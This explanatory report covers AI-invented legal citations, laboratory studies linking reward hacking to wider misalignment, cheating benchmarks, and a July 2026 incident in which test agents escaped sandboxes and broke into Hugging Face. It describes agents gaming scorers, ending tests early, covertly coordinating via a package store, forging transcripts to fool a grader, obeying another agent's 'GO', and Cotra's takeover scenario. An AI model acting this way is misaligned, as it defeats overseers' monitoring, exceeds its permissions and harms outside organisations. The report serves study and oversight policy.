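The rate fell by 95% between the first two models while the number of cases more than tripled. GPT-5.1 came out too late to explain most of the 2025 cases, but it showed that a new model can be worse than an old one.

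Errors can become rarer per citation while the total rises, for two reasons. One is that newer models cite more cases per document. If each citation has a chance p of being invented, a document with k citations has at least one invented citation with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an old model writes five citations in a document, each with a 25% chance of being invented, and a new one writes 20, each with a 1.23% chance. The chance that a document contains at least one invented citation falls from 76% to 22%, a much smaller improvement than the drop per citation. Growth in use also keeps the failure recurring. If people file 1,000 unchecked documents from the old model and later 10,000 from the new one, the number with invented citations rises from about 760 to 2,200. The citation counts are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, whereas the lawyers in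 Mata had at least six in one case.

People can also become less careful as AI improves. Charlotin told KIOS that the trouble arises because AI is "too good — but not perfect" (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

The objection is partly right about today's best models. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law in November 2026, and the best almost never invented a citation, even when working from memory. Cheaper models still did. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with extra legal training invented 11.1%. People who cannot afford a lawyer are likely to use free or cheap models.

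*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an evaluation in which research tools made for lawyers hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. These figures are not comparable with ChatGPT's rates above, because the tools search real documents and the figures include false statements about real cases as well as invented ones. In Charlotin's database, 933 of the 2,203 matters involve a real source that does not support the point it was cited for, which is harder to spot than an invented case.

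Demir tested how models handle a related situation by giving them passages from American rulings and asking which of several listed holdings, or legal conclusions, the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the questions, he had removed the correct holding, so the right answer was "none of these". Six language models, mostly inexpensive recent ones, chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The oldest did worst, so models are improving.

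A detailed study of GPT-3.5's invented airline cases would be of little use now. But the root cause in Mata was that nobody opened the cases before filing, and that can happen with any later model or with a careless human assistant.

### Changing the process

Warning lawyers about invented citations works only if they remember the warning on a busy day. Courts have started to ask for more. California's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that their sources exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that anyone signing a filing vouch for its citations. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to sign such promises and cite invented cases anyway. Rules that require people to label AI-assisted work are weaker still, because labeling work doesn't verify its citations and most legal software will soon include AI.

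One lawyer in the 404 Media collection made a more useful change. After a clerk's AI-written draft embarrassed him, he required staff to give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage highlighted. This exposes invented cases because staff have no ruling to print, unless they have a chatbot write one, as Mata's lawyers did.

Software can do part of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real legal briefs from before 2022 and had AI agents look up the citations. Their agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, their summary of the work, reports that it caught every citation to a non-existent case. It was much worse at checking page numbers, which free databases often lack. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were errors, so a court could not reject filings based on its flags alone.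 Another agent, Claude Code, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged were errors.

Demir accepted a language model's answer only if a different kind of model, which gives probabilities instead of text, chose the same answer. This halved the wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

Liu and colleagues also want free public access to all American case law, so that people without expensive subscriptions can check their citations. Canada already has a free national database, and one of its tribunals has noted that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists. Yet in June 2026, Canada had slightly more recorded cases of invented citations per person than the United States. Free access may make these cases easier for Charlotin to find in Canada, but it clearly does not ensure that people check their citations. Law360 Canada (2026) found that people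 representing themselves had submitted the invented cases in 87 of 111 Canadian decisions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explore an automatic check when someone files a document, which would not depend on anyone remembering to search. The evidence for it comes from planted errors in short excerpts and does not yet show how many invented citations such a check would stop in a working court, or how much time clerks would spend on false alarms.

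## Models that learned to cheat: producing failures in the laboratory

Courts have been able to learn from more than 2,000 recorded cases of invented citations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think the worst AI failure would leave nobody to learn from it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. They divide history into Before, when AI is too weak to do this and people can study its failures, and After, when it is strong enough. Engineers can test their safety methods only in Before, but the methods have to work the first time in After.

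*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes the same argument with the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. Controllers lost contact with it after 11 months of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked, vapours built up in the fuel lines, and restarting the engine set off an explosion. A long enough test on the ground might have revealed the leak, but nobody could repair the probe after launch.

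The book also compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody can see where it is. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder. A commenter replied that even a gradual climb requires people to generalise from failures they can observe to one where "failure kills the observer".

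The reviewer's run of successes is weak evidence about how close anyone is to the top of the ladder. But Yudkowsky and Soares have not shown that the ladder has an exploding rung. A review in Lawfare points out that their thesis depends on open questions, including how hard it is to make AI safe and whether a hostile AI would win.

If they are right, any lessons must come from smaller failures, as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also concluded. Some researchers produce small failures on purpose, in models they can examine and switch off. Their experiments can also test part of the assumption that small failures share causes with large ones.

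### From cheating to sabotage

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The program that rode its bicycle in circles around the target was an early example.

Programming tasks offer many opportunities to cheat, because developers usually score code by running automatic tests, and a model can interfere with the tests instead of writing code that works. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, reported that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code even though they could tell that users would not want this. Clearer instructions would therefore not be enough to stop it.

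A faked test result might waste a programmer's afternoon. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied whether learning to cheat could lead to a worse problem, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not want.

Researchers started with a model that had learned from a large body of text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. They told it about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in invented documents or in its instructions. Then they trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training process, chosen because cheating could earn full marks. One trick was to end the test program early so that it reported success without checking the code.

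The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on misalignment tests that had nothing to do with passing programming tests, showing behavior that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding harmful aims behind a friendly answer. It also cooperated with fictional criminals, and when asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

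The researchers tried several remedies:

- Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment. This is the obvious remedy, but developers have to find the loopholes or detect the cheating.
- Ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats. It still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a tester who only chatted with it would have missed the problem.
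- Safety training on a wider variety of situations worked better.
- Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

The last remedy, inoculation prompting, needs only a line or two in the model's instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested a version that told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case".

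### Why the description changed the lesson

MacDiarmid and colleagues think that training a model to cheat against its designers' wishes also strengthens other bad behaviour, because the two often go together in the text that models learn from. They think that if the instructions allow cheating, the model can cheat and still be an obedient assistant, just as a person can lie in a party game that requires bluffing without being dishonest.

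In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% were misaligned.

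Their controls help explain why. A model trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Insecure code was not enough either. The misalignment almost disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class, so that the assistant was doing what the user wanted.

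The result also differs from a jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to ignore its safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that these models can still refuse directly harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a more mechanical explanation. If an instruction already makes a behaviour likely, the model does not have to change much to produce it. In a simple model of training, the push towards a response is proportional to

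1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gives to that response. Suppose that p is 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The push falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so there is much less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless example, training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instructions told the model to speak Spanish, it later answered in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. For the insecure code, an instruction that described the bad behaviour prevented most of the wider misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention the behaviour did not.

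Some of their results are harder to explain. Training a model to express unusual but harmless tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced some misalignment. And a model that had received the remedy could still misbehave if someone later told it that it wrote insecure code, so the remedy had made the wider misalignment less likely to appear without removing it completely. A different team found the same basic method independently, and its paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the method can reduce reward hacking and flattery too.

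In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They trained copies of the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The researchers then used a second program to break the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that had become more active after the training.

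They called the most important one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the badly trained copies reduced their misalignment. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. They also found that 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

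### Does it happen in other models?

Narrow training on bad examples has produced wider misalignment many times. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On questions outside those subjects, they gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time. The effect varies a lot from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found signs that the original model's internal activity partly predicts which questions will produce misaligned answers.

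The evidence on reward hacking is more mixed. Jose and Stastny reproduced Anthropic's main result with a freely available model, Llama 3.3. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct code would fail and models had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained on the same problems without the loopholes did not. Inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never cheated.

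*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a weaker result. The researchers trained four freely available models, which usually learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. Overall misalignment in the runs they listed ranged from about 2% to 15%. Most of the highest score came from one of the six tests, in which the model framed a colleague for breaking the rules 71% of the time. It scored no more than about 10% on any of the others. In one setting, the largest model became less misaligned after training.

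OpenAI's study included a test closer to ordinary development, in which models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not the broad misalignment that bad advice had caused. There may be unpublished attempts in which a model learned to cheat and nothing else went wrong.

Small and large failures can therefore share a cause in some AI models. These experiments are better evidence of this than Heinrich's triangle, which only counted accidents, because researchers prevented the small failure in otherwise similar training and the more serious ones did not appear. But the connection depends on the model and the training, so a developer cannot assume that stopping one kind of cheating will prevent every other kind of misbehaviour. The serious failures were also responses to invented situations, and they fell far short of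 the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

### Are the experiments too artificial?

Researchers taught these models how to cheat, or hinted at it, and then trained them in environments that rewarded cheating. The resulting failures may not be evidence of how models behave when nobody has tried to make them cheat.

Golechha and colleagues compare their models to the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. They argue that a useful model should go wrong in a way that could plausibly happen during normal training. Anthropic's method meets that test reasonably well, because it used real training tasks and because documents about reward hacking may already be in the text that models learn from. But Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that biologists can compare a mouse with a human patient, while nobody yet has a dangerous future model to compare with these ones.

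The July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face is some evidence from outside the laboratory that cheating can lead to serious incidents, since it began with OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. It does not show that the agents had learned to cheat the way Anthropic's model did.

Another difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. It might then behave unusually well, or play along with an obviously staged story and look worse than it would in real use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to study part of this problem. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred one style of code and that OpenAI's leaders preferred another. The second copy learned the reverse. They then measured

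grader gap = how often the first copy used the first style − how often the second copy did

If the copies used it 90% and 20% of the time, the gap would be 70 percentage points. A large positive gap means the model does what it believes the grader rewards, even against the wishes of the company that made it.

The gap tended to grow as OpenAI's o3 model went through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the gap was 86 points, up from 33 before that training. The researchers also tested whether o3 would keep a promise not to use a forbidden tool. Late in training, its honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A good score on such a test may show only that the model can detect what the tester wants. The researchers' method can reveal this, but it requires access to the model's training,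 which outside evaluators rarely have.

### Will the remedies work elsewhere?

A remedy that works on a deliberately damaged model may not work on one that went wrong by itself. Wang and colleagues reversed the damage in their model with 200 examples partly because they knew what had caused it and how to recognise it.

Inoculation prompting has the most support, but the British researchers, Golechha and colleagues, could not confirm that it helped. A reader pointed out that the instruction to cheat had led to the highest average misalignment in their experiments, the opposite of Anthropic's result. They agreed that their misalignment rates were too low and uncertain to conclude much from. Jose and Stastny got a clearer result, but they tested one model on one set of tasks.

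The researchers also tried to give a model the same message before the training began, which would help a developer who could not control the later training. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model seemed to accept this, and spoke favourably about cheating even when challenged.

Then they trained it on the tasks where it could cheat, and it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of its four runs getting the four highest scores would have been 1 in 126. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between cheating and bad behaviour.

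Anyone who had only questioned the model after it read the documents would have concluded that the remedy worked. This is a strong reason to test a remedy on the failure it should prevent, as with Waymo's school bus fix.

Anthropic has changed its practice because of a failure it deliberately produced in the laboratory, which is rare among developers. Jose and Stastny note that Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave and is used in training them, explicitly includes inoculation prompting. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the change has prevented a serious failure.

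### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

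| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the best and worst models are too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. If each model had 125 runs, a rate of 0.8% is a single case of cheating. The true rate could be as high as about 3.8%, or higher because the runs include repeats. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

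Cheating rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how tempting the tasks are. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, at 11%, while Grok's was 78%. Both tests found that Claude cheated far less than Grok, and that agreement is more informative than either percentage.

CyberScoop reports that the AI Security Institute found no relation between capability and cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and that its researchers blame training methods. Developers can change those methods, so more capable models need not cheat at high rates. When users challenged the models about breaking the rules, the models admitted that it was wrong in fewer than half of their replies.

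Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent with 50 opportunities a day would cheat about once every two and a half days at a rate of 0.8%, and about 31 times a day at 62.8%.

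## The Hugging Face break-in: investigating AI agents that broke the rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. No employee told them to attack anyone. They carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

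The attack injured nobody, and OpenAI says it did not affect customer data. But OpenAI's agents had been escaping their limits in smaller ways for two months, and some of the company's staff knew.

### Two months of warnings

The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. During training in May, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to make the store fetch things from the internet for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give the rest of the chronology:

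| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet | One team noticed some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert to a hacking test but let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Closed the route to administrator control and rebuilt the store, which erased the notes |
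| 7–9 July | Reached the internet by another route and started a new message board | Restarted its tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found login credentials that people had exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 13–19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research network | Began investigating after an alert on 19 July |

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and concluded that OpenAI's own test was probably responsible.

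### Why the July repair did not prevent the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The best chance to stop the agents was probably 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. By then, responders had worked out that agents in a test called ExploitGym were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test, and OpenAI doesn't explain why.

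The crash in July was harder to ignore, and the security team responded by blocking the flaw the agents had used to become administrators, removing a shared login and rebuilding the store. These were sensible software repairs, but the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant, although another team had seen some of it in May. They dealt with the crash as a security problem and had little reason to ask why agents kept looking for security holes. Agents were back on the internet about three hours after the first of the new test runs that outside investigators later studied.

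Rebuilding the store erased the messages and closed one way out, but the models kept what they had learned. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings and for communicating through improvised channels, so it had learned to look for other ways out.

OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI had by then refined its monitoring methods with hindsight, so this was an easy test, like Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

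### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The unreleased research model ran about 95% of them, and a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran the rest.

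Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI's models had never found the right flag for 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

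The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved by the intended method, but OpenAI's models had produced the right flag at least once for 78% of all the tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some of those successes were cheating. OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, so it would not have caught any cheating.

The new message board began when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it, and could have submitted those flags for full marks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have, and they attacked Hugging Face largely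 because they hoped to find out how it worked.

The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scoring for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. This was an unusually indirect kind of reward hacking.

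The agents also worked together. One handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the group. When one agent hesitated, another urged it to go ahead, arguing that its score was already lost and the information would save hundreds.

More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused, including one that called it malicious. According to OpenAI, another agent stopped on the grounds that it should not harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated that message as permission, although the other agent had no authority to grant it.

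### The limits of a six-day investigation

Three investigators worked for six days, and each had about 72 transcripts to review per day. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words). The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These AI assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a lot of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project without making clear that the agent had disguised it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying to them but are not confident they would have noticed.

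Some of the evidence was also false. Agents had developed a way to deceive the imagined grader by making their records show one command while the computer ran another. The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the entries they found were small, fairly obvious tests of the technique, and better forgeries may have gone unnoticed.

OpenAI controlled much of the rest of the investigation. It set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned remedies. The company could remove anything from the report that was not already public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their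 conclusions. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in.

OpenAI had restricted access to the main research model after the incident, so the investigators could not use it to test causes as the laboratory experiments on cheating did. For example, they could not give the model solvable tasks to see whether it still looked for a message board.

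The counts of agents and messages are probably accurate, because they come from a nearly complete copy of the main board. The findings about motives are less certain, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail and a model's written reasoning is only indirect evidence of what caused its behaviour.

OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back twice to fill gaps. It had chosen the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which would have made attackers look more common than they were. The later set of 1,196 covered agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

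### OpenAI's account and its remedies

OpenAI published its findings on the same day, 26 August. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on two points that affect what should be done.

OpenAI's technical report explains the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, though its shorter summary acknowledges that many agents continued after they had the right flag. Hiding the answers better might have stopped the agents if they had only wanted answers, but it would not have stopped agents that already had them.

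It is also unclear whether the falsified records affected OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, but the investigators found altered entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record, but neither account establishes whether they do. This matters because OpenAI now relies heavily on monitors.

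Its main remedies are:

- stronger sandboxes, with separate layers of protection so that one flaw no longer opens a route to the internet;
- monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, with staff expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false;
- training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for help or stopping, and that teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents;
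- clearer rules on who must report a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

The last of these deals directly with what went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. That is a large effect, but a figure per agent can mislead when agents share what they find. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an attack. It is then almost certain that at least one will. If each agent's chance falls 100-fold, the chance that at least one starts an attack is still

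1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000 ≈ 18%

The numbers are invented, and agents with better instructions might also be less willing to follow the first agent. But in July, one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in.

OpenAI let outsiders test its internal monitoring system. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. Finding them in a planned test is better than finding them through another incident, but they also mean that the monitors were not yet a dependable last defence.

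### Was it the last clear warning?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, giving her own opinion the same week, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with typical cases of reward hacking six months earlier, in which single agents had edited a test or opened an answer file.

In Cotra's scenario, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems that might detect it. People keep supplying computing power and building better models, which join the operation and extend it. The company gradually hands over its work to AI systems it no longer controls, and governments also come to depend on those systems. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The July agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Later agents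 might hide well, and companies might play down what they find, so she was not sure another warning this clear would come in time.

OpenAI's technical report describes the break-in more calmly, as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. But much the same combination had occurred in the same test in late June, when agents took over the package store. That makes two such events in three weeks, so "outlier" is not a very accurate description.

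One reader of Cotra's essay offered a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to finish their tasks, and communicating and concealing things helped them do so. The evidence from July fits this well. When Hugging Face cut them off, some agents just noted that their access had stopped working and waited. Still, Cotra's scenario does not require agents to want power for its own sake. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator access, which did not require the earlier agents to still be running.

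"More than 50% of the way" is hard to assess, because nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. Her worry about disclosure is easier to check. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites, which OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. There were further warnings after July, but the public learned of this one only because journalists found it.

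### Anthropic searches its own records

The incident led Anthropic to look for the same failure in 141,006 of its own test sessions. It found that Claude models had hacked into three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, which had occurred in January in sessions that its first review missed.

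Spot checks would probably not have found these incidents. If each of the first three had occupied a single session, a random sample of 1,000 sessions would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. This explanation is more useful than blaming the configuration error alone, because the error explains why Claude could reach real companies but not why it attacked them.

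On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had proposed a standard for investigating such cases. It wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would also ask which training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it.

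To answer these questions, researchers would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its six days at OpenAI, it worked mostly on the first set of questions.

Anthropic offered better terms, giving METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. METR's public list of updates showed no findings from this inquiry by 5 November, but the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation, so this is weak evidence that there were none. A METR report on Anthropic published that day covered how much AI speeds up the company's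 research and was separate from the hacking inquiry, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

### What the law required

Very little of what the public knows about the break-in was disclosed because the law required it. Fortune (2026) reports that other AI executives pressed OpenAI for details in July, and that the company promised a technical report once its review was complete.

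California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report certain critical incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. State officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

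GovAI makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Require developers to report near misses as well as harm.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
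7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The case supports several of these measures. A rule on near misses might have forced someone to write up what happened in June, and the write-up might have alerted the people who handled the July crash to the May sightings. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were involved. The transcripts did not show when each action took place, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times. The legal protection would resemble aviation's arrangement for pilots, but it would be harder to design for a company that faces large claims from the people it harmed.

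A law that covers near misses in testing could also produce an enormous number of reports. In May 2026, a METR report documented 44 incidents at four companies, and with tens of thousands of agents running at once, trivial violations must be common. Regulators would need a way to pick out cases like the one in June, which had not yet harmed any outsider.

### The case for a federal investigator

H.R. 9333, the bill before Congress that could lead to federal incident reporting, would not by itself give anyone the power to investigate. In Common Dreams, the experts Arnold and Llerena argue for a federal body modeled on the NTSB, which can investigate a crash without the airline's permission. The body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with groups such as METR. They point out that no agency now has both the authority and the expertise to do this, and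 that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent.

Politicians have tried to get answers themselves. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs of its incidents, then complained that the company had not released them and had not fully answered most of his questions (Casar, 2026). A member of Congress writing alone cannot compel a reply, which supports the case for a body that can.

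There are reasonable objections to an investigator modeled on the NTSB. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period. Most people who understand these systems work for the companies that build them. A detailed public account of how agents escaped could help someone repeat the attack, so some secrecy is legitimate. Recommendations may also be ignored if the investigator cannot enforce them, as some of the NTSB's were after Tempe.

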